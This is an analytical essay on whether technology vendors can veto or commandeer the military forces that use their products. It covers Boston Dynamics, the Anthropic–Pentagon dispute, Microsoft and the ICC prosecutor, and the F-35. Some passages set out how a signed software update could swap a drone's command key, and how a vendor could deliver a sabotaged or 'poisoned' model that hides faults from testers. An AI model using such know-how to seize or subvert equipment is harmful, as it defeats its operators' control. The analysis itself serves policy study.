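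MSCHF, an art group in Brooklyn, tested Boston Dynamics' power over its robots in February 2021. It had bought a Spot outright for about $75,000 and mounted a paintball gun on its back. For a few hours on 24 February, members of the public were to take two-minute turns driving the robot around a gallery over the internet and firing the gun. MSCHF wanted people to think about the future of such robots. Digital Trends' *They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot* reported that Boston Dynamics had suggested that Spot paint pictures instead. The Art Newspaper's *Artist collective strap paintball gun to robot dog* reported MSCHF's claims that the company offered it two free robots to remove the gun and that every Spot had a "backdoor override".

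Michael Perry, a vice-president at Boston Dynamics, denied that the company could switch a robot off instantly. He told Digital Trends that it could revoke the robot's licence, cutting the robot off from the server that supplies its periodic updates, and that the robot would then no longer be active. He had told the Associated Press in June 2020, in a report carried by NDTV, that the company could refuse repairs and decline to renew the licence, and that the robot would eventually deactivate. Both descriptions are more like a permission that expires than a kill switch, though neither makes clear how long a robot would keep working.

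The company condemned the project publicly. According to Vice's *Boston Dynamics*, an article on the dispute, it warned that customers who broke its terms would void their warranty. But Perry thought it "unclear" whether MSCHF had broken them, and said the company was considering its legal options. MSCHF was hoping for a shutdown, which its programmer Matt Rayfield said would bring "a whole second wave of press". The event went ahead and ended with Spot malfunctioning, according to The Conversation's *Is Spot a good dog?*, which gives no cause. There is therefore no good evidence that Boston Dynamics ever used its power.

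Boston Dynamics' *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* explains that in 2022 the company led six robotics firms in pledging not to weaponise their general-purpose robots, citing makeshift attempts by a few people to arm them. The firms also promised to try to keep customers from arming the robots, but ZME Science's *Major tech companies pledge against robot weaponization* noted that they had yet to work out how. The signatories did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. That exception is understandable, but a government putting down protests would also say it was upholding its laws.

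### Four conditions

A vendor can provide the check that a soldier provides by refusing orders only if it knows of the abuse, is willing to act, is able to stop the force, and can survive the government's retaliation. If each condition has a 70% chance of holding when the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. This is a poor safeguard, although a one-in-four chance of losing the army halfway through might still deter a commander planning a coup. If the force depended on three vendors, each able to stop it alone and each deciding independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise to about 56%. Vendors in the same country would not be fully independent, because one government could put pressure on all of them.

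**Knowledge.** A vendor has to know about misuse before it can respond. MSCHF advertised what it was doing, but few armies will. A company that hosts an AI model may be able to see suspicious requests, but one that only renews licences learns little about how the customer uses the equipment. It may have to rely on journalists or on leaks from inside the force, and these reports are likely to conflict in the first days of a coup.

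A vendor may be unwilling to refuse an abusive client because it would lose a customer, perhaps its largest. Some companies have nevertheless cut off such clients, and the AI company Anthropic has set limits on military use of its models. Written conditions help because executives can point to a rule that the customer accepted, but they do not settle whether the customer has broken it. Boston Dynamics could not decide whether the use of a paintball gun in an art gallery broke its rules, and a violation would be harder to establish against a general who claims emergency powers and has better lawyers.

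A vendor's refusal can restrain a force only if it takes effect before the force has done what its commander wants, and only if the commander has no other supplier. A competitor with looser terms may be willing to supply the force instead. Jiren Parikh, who ran the rival robot maker Ghost Robotics, said that his company sold only to the United States and its allies but would not dictate how they used the robots.

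A vendor's veto has to survive pressure from the government it restrains, which can cancel the company's contracts, prosecute its executives or seize its servers. A foreign vendor is harder to reach, though its home government could put pressure on it too. The vendor also has to hold out until the equipment stops working. In the earlier example of patrol drones that renew their 30-day licences daily, the government would have almost a month after the vendor stopped renewals to get hold of the signing key.

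## The case against a private veto over government forces

On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American Secretary of War, accused the AI company Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for two purposes. Within a week Hegseth had formally designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*). Anthropic sued.

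Hegseth was appealing to a widely held view that no company may decide what a lawful government's forces do. Defenders of the view can argue from democratic authority, reliability in combat, or the equal treatment of customers. Answering one of these arguments may not answer the others.

### Democratic authority

American voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which funds and regulates them. They cannot elect or remove the head of a software company. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Elon Musk's 2022 decisions about Starlink in Ukraine are open to the same objection.

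The argument against a private veto applies even when the company's chief executive has good judgement. A company that blocks an unjust operation this year sets a precedent for companies to block operations, and its next chief executive may do so for worse reasons. A government that needs a company's permission to use its army is also less able to do what voters elected it to do.

Anthropic accepted much of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy harshly criticised the Pentagon's conduct but argued that Congress, rather than a company's terms of service, should set the legal limits on AI in war and on the surveillance of citizens.

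Democratic authority is a much stronger argument against disabling equipment in use than against refusing to supply it. A company that turns down a contract leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, whereas one that disables a weapon during a battle takes the decision whether to use it away from the commander. Even an elected government needs a law to compel a private firm to work for it, and in the United States the Defense Production Act sometimes allows this.

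### Reliability in combat

The Pentagon argued that letting companies dictate terms of use could create risks or delays for soldiers during operations, according to Defense One's *Pentagon’s war on Anthropic based on ‘dubious’ legal thinking and ideology* (2026). As an example, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits.

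Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but an officer would have reason to dislike the offer. Suppose a missile is four minutes from a ship and the crew needs an exception before the ship's defences can respond. The crew would have to spend part of that time finding someone at Anthropic to approve it.

Soldiers need to know before a fight what their equipment will do, and a private veto could leave them uncertain even if the company always judged wisely. A vendor can meet much of this objection by setting limits on the equipment's use in advance and never changing them during an operation.

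Soldiers are harder to protect when the vendor leaves altogether. A defence official told Defense One that parts of US Central Command had used Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, after the military had spent hundreds of hours training it. The official said that the command had many AI tools and that the ban would not affect operations, but that replacing Claude would not be quick or easy. Such a force may lose capability even if the vendor gives it months of notice.

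Anthropic also argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model would identify a target, decide to attack and launch the weapon. An army has good reason to listen when a manufacturer warns that equipment may fail, but it can still insist on running its own tests and making the final decision.

### Equal treatment

A vendor can also wrong a customer by singling it out. An electricity company connects households regardless of their politics. If a vendor served one elected government's army but refused to serve another's for the same work, or dropped a customer after an election, it would be taking political sides. On this view, a vendor should publish its terms and apply them equally to every customer, whatever it thinks of the government in office.

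This argument does little to support the Pentagon. Anthropic's two limits had been in its terms for military work from the start, so it had not invented them for the Trump administration. Those terms were also looser than the ones for ordinary customers and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. By asking Anthropic to drop the remaining limits, the Pentagon was asking for better treatment than other customers received.

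Treating all customers identically can also serve some of them badly. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to adapt the service to the CDC's work. Equal treatment therefore has to mean giving similar customers similar terms, and someone must still decide which customers are similar.

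### From contract talks to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the military had used a government version since March 2025. The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on both sides' emails. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

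Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not considered when they wrote the existing rules. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, which made the Pentagon's position in the dispute a general policy.

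Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

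Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. His formal letter reached the company on 4 March.

The government's actions were hard to reconcile. On the day the letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Trump's order had made no distinction between uses, though a government could consistently find a company useful for defending computer networks and too risky for weapons. A defence official who evaluates supply-chain threats told Defense One there was no evidence that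 Claude posed such a threat.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

### Contract, training and remote disablement

Much of the argument over Anthropic's "veto" did not distinguish between a rule in a contract, a behavior trained into a model and the power to switch the model off. These differ in what they can stop and in the evidence that Anthropic had them.

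A contract term is only a promise by the customer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could neither technically enforce its usage policy for military work nor directly see how the Pentagon used the model. If officials had secretly used Claude for mass surveillance, the company might have learned of it from a journalist or not at all. It could then have protested, sued or refused to supply the next model, but the copy already in use would have kept running.

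A model trained to avoid certain tasks may refuse them wherever it runs, even with no connection to the company. Training therefore resembles the limit that the United States built into Ukraine's HIMARS launchers before delivery. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, gave considerable weight to the company's power to build in such limits. The majority noted that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

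The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, but they can find only the refusals they think to look for. At the hearing in May 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their concern is reasonable, but it applies to every company's model, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models.

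Remote disablement was the government's most alarming charge. In a memo dated 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and on 17 March he told the California court that this was reasonably likely.

Anthropic replied in an April filing that it has no kill switch, no technical control and no visibility once the Pentagon has deployed a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. It gave the California court more detail, saying that a deployed model does not change and that Anthropic cannot open, alter or stop it. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests and decides whether to install. The government version scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the scoring cannot interrupt the model.

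These statements came from Anthropic's staff, who had an interest in making them. But the government was auditing Anthropic's software on its own systems and offered the court no evidence to contradict the statements. The government also changed its argument. By 24 March Michael was writing only about the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later said real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and that Anthropic might instead deliver a "poisoned" model.

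On this evidence, Anthropic could not have stopped a military operation already under way. It could only have withheld newer models, which would not stop a force that already had what it needed. These findings may not apply to a company that runs the model for the Pentagon on its own servers.

The fear that a vendor might sabotage its own model is harder to dismiss, because the vendor could in principle hide the fault from testers. But a company willing to do that would be unlikely to feel bound by a contract, so making Anthropic sign an "any lawful use" clause would not have removed the danger.

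Another question was whether Anthropic had ever tried to interfere. The D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation then under way, and wrote that the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure Claude would perform as needed. The California order describes a smaller incident, in which an Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with another contractor. Nobody identified any step to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The executive's question might still unsettle a commander, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic planned to interfere.

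### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. One lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from sensitive military computer systems. Anthropic contested its use in the Northern District of California, along with the wider bans Trump and Hegseth had announced. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to exclusions under that act go straight to the D.C. Circuit.

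On 26 March 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, which temporarily blocked the bans and the designation under the first law. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Axios reported that the two rulings together kept Anthropic out of new Pentagon contracts but let it continue working with other agencies.

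The final rulings divided in the same way. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. Katsas and Rao held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential, and that the company's chance to contest the decision afterwards was enough.

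Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The 2018 Act refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with no need for a bad motive, and focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

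Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the Act to target "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a certain threat as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a narrower purpose. CCIA, a technology trade group, is not neutral because it supported Anthropic in court, but its concern for other contractors follows fairly directly from the ruling.

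The First Amendment disagreement is harder to attribute to wording, because both courts were judging the government's reasons for acting against the same company. Lin had better evidence of a wish to punish than the D.C. Circuit's summary suggests, since Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk had grown. However, the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion, and the Pentagon had an obvious practical reason not to buy a product on terms it disliked. The Pentagon's position would have been much stronger if it had simply ended the contract.

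In early December 2026 the exclusion under the 2018 Act was apparently still in force. On 13 October Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and no decision had been reported. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed against the March injunction, but both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

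### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after the deadline passed, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the deal ruled out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. Two of these limits closely resemble ones the Pentagon had just refused to accept from Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's deal.

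Duffy asked what would happen if the government broke the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI had answered that it could terminate the contract, as with any contract, and added, "We don't expect that to happen." Duffy thought the structural limits OpenAI had negotiated on the Pentagon's use of its models were significant, but she argued that the company could enforce the contract only by leaving. Anthropic had also assumed it could leave, but the government designated it a security risk even though the company had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

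The value of the right to leave depends largely on whether the vendor hosts the model or the customer runs its own copy. A vendor that wants to enforce its terms should prefer cloud-only deployment, while a general worried about reliability should prefer that the military run its own copy.

A government that accepted cloud-only deployment could instead demand a contract clause forbidding the vendor to suspend service. This would protect soldiers from a sudden cut-off but remove the vendor's only remedy for a breach. A notice period would be less drastic, but it involves the same trade-off as a long licence, because a government could use the months meant for the army to find a replacement to complete a coup.

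Hegseth announced that Anthropic must keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Anthropic argued in court that the government could hardly need its product for half a year and also fear sabotage. The delay suggests that officials worried more about losing Claude than about what it might do, though it doesn't prove that their fear was insincere, because removing software hastily in wartime carries its own risks.

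### How much "any lawful use" rules out

A demand for "any lawful use" sounds modest because it doesn't ask the vendor to help with crimes. The usual objection is that lawfulness is a weak limit when the customer makes the law or decides what it means. A government can pass a statute permitting the surveillance it wants. More often, its lawyers interpret an old statute generously, sometimes in secret, and the programme runs for years before a court considers it. Laws also go out of date. A rule written when analysts had to read files one by one may allow far more collection than lawmakers imagined, once a model can read everything.

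The Anthropic dispute provides some support for this reply. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, though government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed it. Several agencies nevertheless cut off Claude within hours of Trump's order, and some defence contractors began looking for ways to drop it. The injunction came 27 days after the two announcements. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in August that Hegseth had still not withdrawn his order.

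Defenders of government authority can point to the same events, in which a judge blocked the order and the government lost on most of its claims in her court. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress can change it, and citizens can vote out members who will not. A company's interpretation of the law is no more reliable than the government's, and it is harder to challenge because a company can often enforce its view without asking a judge.

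This answer is persuasive in a country with independent courts and enough time for them to act. Congress has been a weaker check. Duffy found that by 27 February it had apparently contributed only a letter from four senators urging both sides to keep talking. Still, slow lawmaking does not give a company the right to make the rules.

The answer fails when a government has captured its courts or ignores them, because "any lawful use" then permits whatever the ruler wants. The democratic argument against a vendor's veto also fails in that case, because it depends on voters and judges being able to hold the government to account.

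The cases in between are harder. In the first days of an emergency, a president may order troops or machines into a city under an untested law, and a vendor cannot know whether the courts will uphold the order. If the vendor refuses to cooperate, it may obstruct a lawful government during a real crisis, but if it cooperates and a court strikes the order down a month later, the force may already have done what the president wanted.

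## The case that vendor control concentrates power

A week after CNN reported that someone had locked the Melitopol harvesters, the science-fiction writer and technology critic Cory Doctorow argued on his site, Pluralistic, that this was "not a feel-good story". The lock that stopped the looters could also stop anyone else, including a farmer who had paid for the machine. In *Podcasting "About Those Killswitched Ukrainian Tractors"*, Doctorow (2022) wrote that anyone who can "pressure, hack, or convince" Deere can disable any of its tractors, anywhere. A government could pressure the company, an intruder could hack it, and its own managers might disable tractors for purely commercial reasons.

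Doctorow thinks Deere built its locks to stop American farmers from repairing their own tractors. Such locks can easily serve other purposes. He compares the tractors to cars sold on risky loans, which dealers can immobilise when the owner misses a payment. Some of these cars also stop when they leave a permitted area, and he describes families stranded beyond phone coverage because they had crossed a county line without noticing. An intruder who breaks into a dealer's system can stop every car the dealer has sold.

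He conceded that a machine without a kill switch is slightly more attractive to thieves, but thought the switch was a much greater risk. That is less obvious for weapons, since a stolen tractor costs its owner money, whereas ISIS used the armour it captured in Mosul to take a dam. But a kill switch that fails or that the wrong people control also does more damage in battle than at harvest time, so both risks are greater for military equipment.

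In *The mad king's digital killswitch*, Doctorow (2025) warned that President Trump could order Deere to immobilise every tractor, and considered this more likely than Russian hackers doing so. He did not explain what law would permit such an order. American sanctions law can permit one against some foreign customers, and an official in The Hague has already lost his email account because of it.

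### Why networks form hubs

A theory from political science explains why a government might find vendor control ready to use. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) asked how economic networks that companies built for profit came to give a few states power over the rest. They begin with hubs, the members of a network that have far more connections than the others.

Hubs grow because newcomers tend to join whatever already has many members. A service often becomes more useful as more people use it, and its operator learns from the traffic. Once most users have joined, a better rival has to persuade many of them to move at about the same time.

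SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions, shows how hard hubs are to avoid. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that one New York bank was developing. SWIFT then became a much larger hub than the one they had feared, growing from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

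A state with legal authority over a hub can make the operator hand over information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the **panopticon effect**, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. The state can also limit or punish others' use of the hub, which they call the **chokepoint effect**. Each effect also requires suitable laws and agencies at home. In 2019, Farrell and Newman thought that the United States and its allies could use SWIFT both to watch banks and to cut them off. They thought Washington could also use the internet to watch others, but lacked the institutions to have other countries cut off from the network.

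From the first sale, the vendor's servers are a hub to which every connected machine reports. With access to the machines' fault codes and positions, the vendor's home government would know how many of a foreign army's vehicles work and where they are. It could also order the vendor to stop renewing the army's licences. The army would notice if its licences lapsed, but it might never learn that anyone had read the data.

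"Enshittification" is Doctorow's word for an online platform treating its users worse because they can no longer easily leave. In July 2025, Farrell extended the theory to weapons in *The enshittification of American hegemony*, arguing that allies who buy the F-35 or rely on Starlink are in a similar position, dependent on the goodwill of a foreign government.

The theory fits some kinds of equipment better than others. Farrell and Newman exempt goods that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure, which would cover rifle ammunition and perhaps simple drones built from widely sold parts. A fighter jet that needs one company's software for thirty years is much more like SWIFT.

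### The prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, a few months earlier. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to Khan. An Associated Press report from May, Quell (2025), *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, cited court staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. His bank accounts in Britain were also blocked.

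Microsoft (2025) replied that at no point did it "cease or suspend its services to the ICC", but acknowledged that months of contact with the court had preceded "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". Microsoft was denying that it had cut off the court as a whole, which the Associated Press had not alleged in the passage about Khan's email. It did not say who had disconnected the prosecutor. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in June that Microsoft had suspended his account in consultation with the court and had since changed its policy.

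Microsoft then gave the British Parliament a different account. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told MPs on 10 February that ending Khan's service was the court's decision, "not Microsoft's" (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). According to The Register's *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*, Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct the evidence and apologised for an "inaccuracy". Most likely, Microsoft disconnected Khan with the court's knowledge and kept serving everyone else there.

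Lawfare called the episode "an ambiguous precedent" for an American kill switch, which is fair, since the court kept its systems. But the White House had no authority over the court and didn't need access to its computers. It gave an order to a company, and a prosecutor in another country lost his email within about three months. His job was to restrain the use of force by prosecuting war crimes, which anyone who hopes that vendors will stop such crimes has to take into account.

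Charlie Maynard, one of the MPs, suggested to Milward that Washington could put much more pressure on Microsoft than anyone else could. Milward replied that if Microsoft "started willingly cutting off our customers", it would soon have no business. The risk of losing business is a real restraint on a company acting alone, but sanctions leave the company no choice.

The dispute grew in the autumn of 2026. CNews reported that the International Criminal Court had decided to give up all information systems owned by companies under American jurisdiction (*Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США*, 2026). On 9 October the United States put the court itself on its sanctions list (Kumar and Tiwari, *US Sanctions And Threat To Independent International Justice*, 2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, relayed a report in the Dutch newspaper de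 Volkskrant that a Treasury licence issued that day let American IT companies continue to supply and maintain the court's software, with no end date (*媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作*, 2026).

If that report is right, the court's software now depends on permission from the government trying to punish it. Washington can gain influence from this without cutting anything off, since the court has to consider what might change the Treasury's mind. In an interview in *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), the scholar Benjamin Thorne suggested that the American administration may see the court as "an institutional pilot".

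### From stopping a force to commanding it

Khan lost a service, but someone who controls a robot's software might do more than take the robot away from its owner, because a channel that can deliver new software can usually change what the machine does. Doctorow mentions cars that intruders could steer, brake and accelerate over the internet. He also describes the police access that American law requires in network switches, which lets anyone with the right credential "listen in, block, or spoof" the data. Spoofing goes further than the veto that blocking provides, because it sends false data that appears to come from someone else.

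Suppose a government's 300 patrol drones install any update that carries the vendor's signature. They obey an order only if it carries the interior ministry's signature, which they check with a public key stored in their software. An update could replace that key with another, without anyone breaking the ministry's encryption. The drones would then reject the ministry's orders and obey whoever held the secret key that matched the new one. The vendor's signature on the update would still be valid, because a signature shows only who approved the software, whatever that software does.

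To change the drones' software, someone needs the vendor's signing key, enough knowledge of the source code to write a working version, and a way to install it. The vendor has all three as part of its normal business. A well-placed employee might have them too, and a government could try to force the company to cooperate. An intruder who stole only the key would still have to write the software.

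This power is greater than a veto. A company that can only stop the drones can prevent a massacre or make its customer lose a battle, but it cannot send the drones to arrest the cabinet. Forethought warns of robots secretly loyal to the company that built them, and this power makes that risk harder to guard against, because the hidden code need not be present when the buyer inspects the robots. The company could add it in a routine update years later and set it to activate on a certain date, like the compressor lock in the Newag train.

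There is no well-known case of a vendor taking over a customer's weapons in this way, and a careful army could make it difficult. It could test each update on a few machines before installing it on the rest, much as the Pentagon tests new versions of Claude. Testing gives weaker protection when the vendor runs the software itself. An article in Small Wars Journal warns about officers who reason and draft with AI tools whose updates are "outside direct military control". A vendor could influence those officers' decisions without changing any weapons.

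Whether a vendor can only stop a force, or can also redirect it, depends on the design:

| Design | Can the vendor stop the force? | Can the vendor redirect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spare parts from the vendor | Yes, as stocks run out | No, if the parts contain no software |
| Expiring licence on a device whose software the vendor cannot change | Yes, when the licence ends | No, unless a flaw lets a false licence run code |
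| Network carrying orders that the user encrypts and signs | Yes, if the force needs the network | It cannot forge orders, but it can block or delay some of them |
| Network carrying unprotected orders | Yes, if the force needs the network | Yes, by forging orders |
| Updates that install automatically | Yes | Yes, within what the software controls |
| Updates that the user tests and installs | Only through a hidden fault, or slowly by withholding updates | Only if a harmful change passes the tests |
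| Hosted model that helps choose targets or plan operations | Yes, if the force cannot work without it | Yes, by changing the answers |

What a vendor can do to equipment remotely depends partly on what the software controls. Yutong could in theory have stopped an Oslo bus through its link to the power supply, but it would have needed access to the steering to steer the bus.

Limiting vendors to expiring licences may not stop them from gaining command of the equipment. A licence check needs signed software to protect it from the owner, and whoever holds the signing key could also redirect a drone. A veto that can survive a determined owner therefore tends to give its holder the power of command too.

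One way to let a vendor ground drones without letting it give them orders is to put the licence check on a small chip whose program nobody can change. The chip would cut power to the motors when the licence ended, and the owner would hold the signing key for all the other software. However, an engineer with a soldering iron might bypass the chip, and no update could fix a flaw in it.

A vendor can decide who wins a conflict even if it can only disable equipment. If officers planning a coup had 150 drones and officers resisting it had another 150, a vendor that could refuse licences drone by drone could decide which side won. It would have less influence if it could only stop the whole fleet at once.

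### Whether rival vendors would disperse the power

The usual reply is that competition would prevent any one company or government from holding so much power. Farrell and Newman attribute a version of this reply to the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who argued that global networks have several possible hubs and that inequalities within them are likely to shrink as gaps fill.

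For a robot force, the benefit depends on how the army divides its purchases. Suppose each vendor has an independent 2% chance each year of losing control of its signing key. An army that buys all 300 drones from one vendor has a 2% chance of losing the whole fleet. If it buys 100 from each of three vendors, the chance of losing at least 100 rises to about 6%, but the chance of losing all 300 falls to eight in a million. Splitting the purchase is worthwhile for an army worried about a takeover, but it weakens vendors' ability to restrain the army, because a single company's refusal would ground only a third of the drones.

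If every drone needed all three companies, say for its software, radio link and licences, any one of them could stop the whole fleet. That would strengthen the veto, but it would also make it easier for an intruder to ground the army's drones during a war.

In practice, a buyer has few suppliers to divide its purchases among. London Review of Books' *Collective property private control* lists the five "primes" that dominate American defence contracting: Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon and General Dynamics. A buyer has even less choice after a sale, because an air force usually cannot ask Boeing to update a Lockheed Martin fighter. All five companies are American, so a foreign army that bought from each of them would still depend on one government.

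Buying from another country helps only if that country's companies can withstand the same pressure. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, looks like the kind of supplier the International Criminal Court would need to stop using American technology. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reported that ProcoliX gave up its contracts with the court and that IT companies were cutting ties with it for fear of American sanctions.

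European firms are trying to arrange some protection. Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) reports that the German software company SAP agreed with Microsoft to keep Microsoft's services running for SAP's government cloud clients in an emergency, including one caused by sanctions. This would put a second company between a shutdown order and the user. But SAP would presumably still need Microsoft's updates, so the services might degrade gradually instead of stopping at once.

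Power is spreading among governments more clearly than among companies. In *The Weaponized World Economy* (August 2025), Farrell wrote that the United States was discovering what it is like when others use economic weapons against it. A buyer that can choose between American and Chinese equipment has some protection against both governments, especially if each wants the sale. But the buyer's citizens may gain nothing, because neither government has to object when a friendly ruler uses the equipment on a crowd.

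A ruler could avoid foreign pressure by buying only from domestic companies. Where the courts are weak, the ruler could then command the vendor as well as the police, and no outside party could refuse.

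## How fast a force declines without its vendor: the F-35

Most governments cannot equip their forces from domestic companies alone, and many American allies have bought the F-35, Lockheed Martin's stealth fighter. By March 2025 the company had made about 1,100 for 16 armed services, according to *Trump’s trade war could claim a new victim* (Dazio and Copp, 2025). A fleet that lost American support would still fly the next day, but it would weaken over the following weeks and months. The speed of that decline mostly determines whether a supplier can use it as a veto.

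### The kill-switch debate

In early March 2025 the United States cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. Newspapers across Europe then asked whether Washington could switch off the F-35s it had sold to its allies. The Pentagon's F-35 Joint Program Office, which oversees support for every country that flies the jet, answered on 18 March, "There is no kill switch." Lockheed said it delivers all the systems and data customers need to sustain the aircraft.

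Trevithick and Rogoway (2025) reported in *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* that some buyers had already said much the same. General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, said of a remote shutdown, "We have no indication that this is possible." The Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics from outside, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use them in its own defence.

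The denials are probably true. Trevithick and Rogoway knew of no evidence for a switch in any F-35, and Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist, wrote in RUSI's *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps* that none exists. The Pentagon also has a good reason not to want one, because it flies more than 800 of the jets and an enemy who discovered the switch might be able to use it against them.

But the buyers can offer little proof. Vansina was reporting that he had seen no evidence, and American policy bars most foreign users from running independent tests outside the United States. The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025) puts the jet's software at more than eight million lines of code, so a buyer could easily miss something.

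The denial also does not address the more likely danger that Washington stops helping. Nuno Melo, then Portugal's defence minister, worried about "limitations in use, maintenance, components", according to an article carried by Lockheed Martin. The program office responded to such worries by promising all users "full functionality and support", but this is a statement of intent that a later administration could change.

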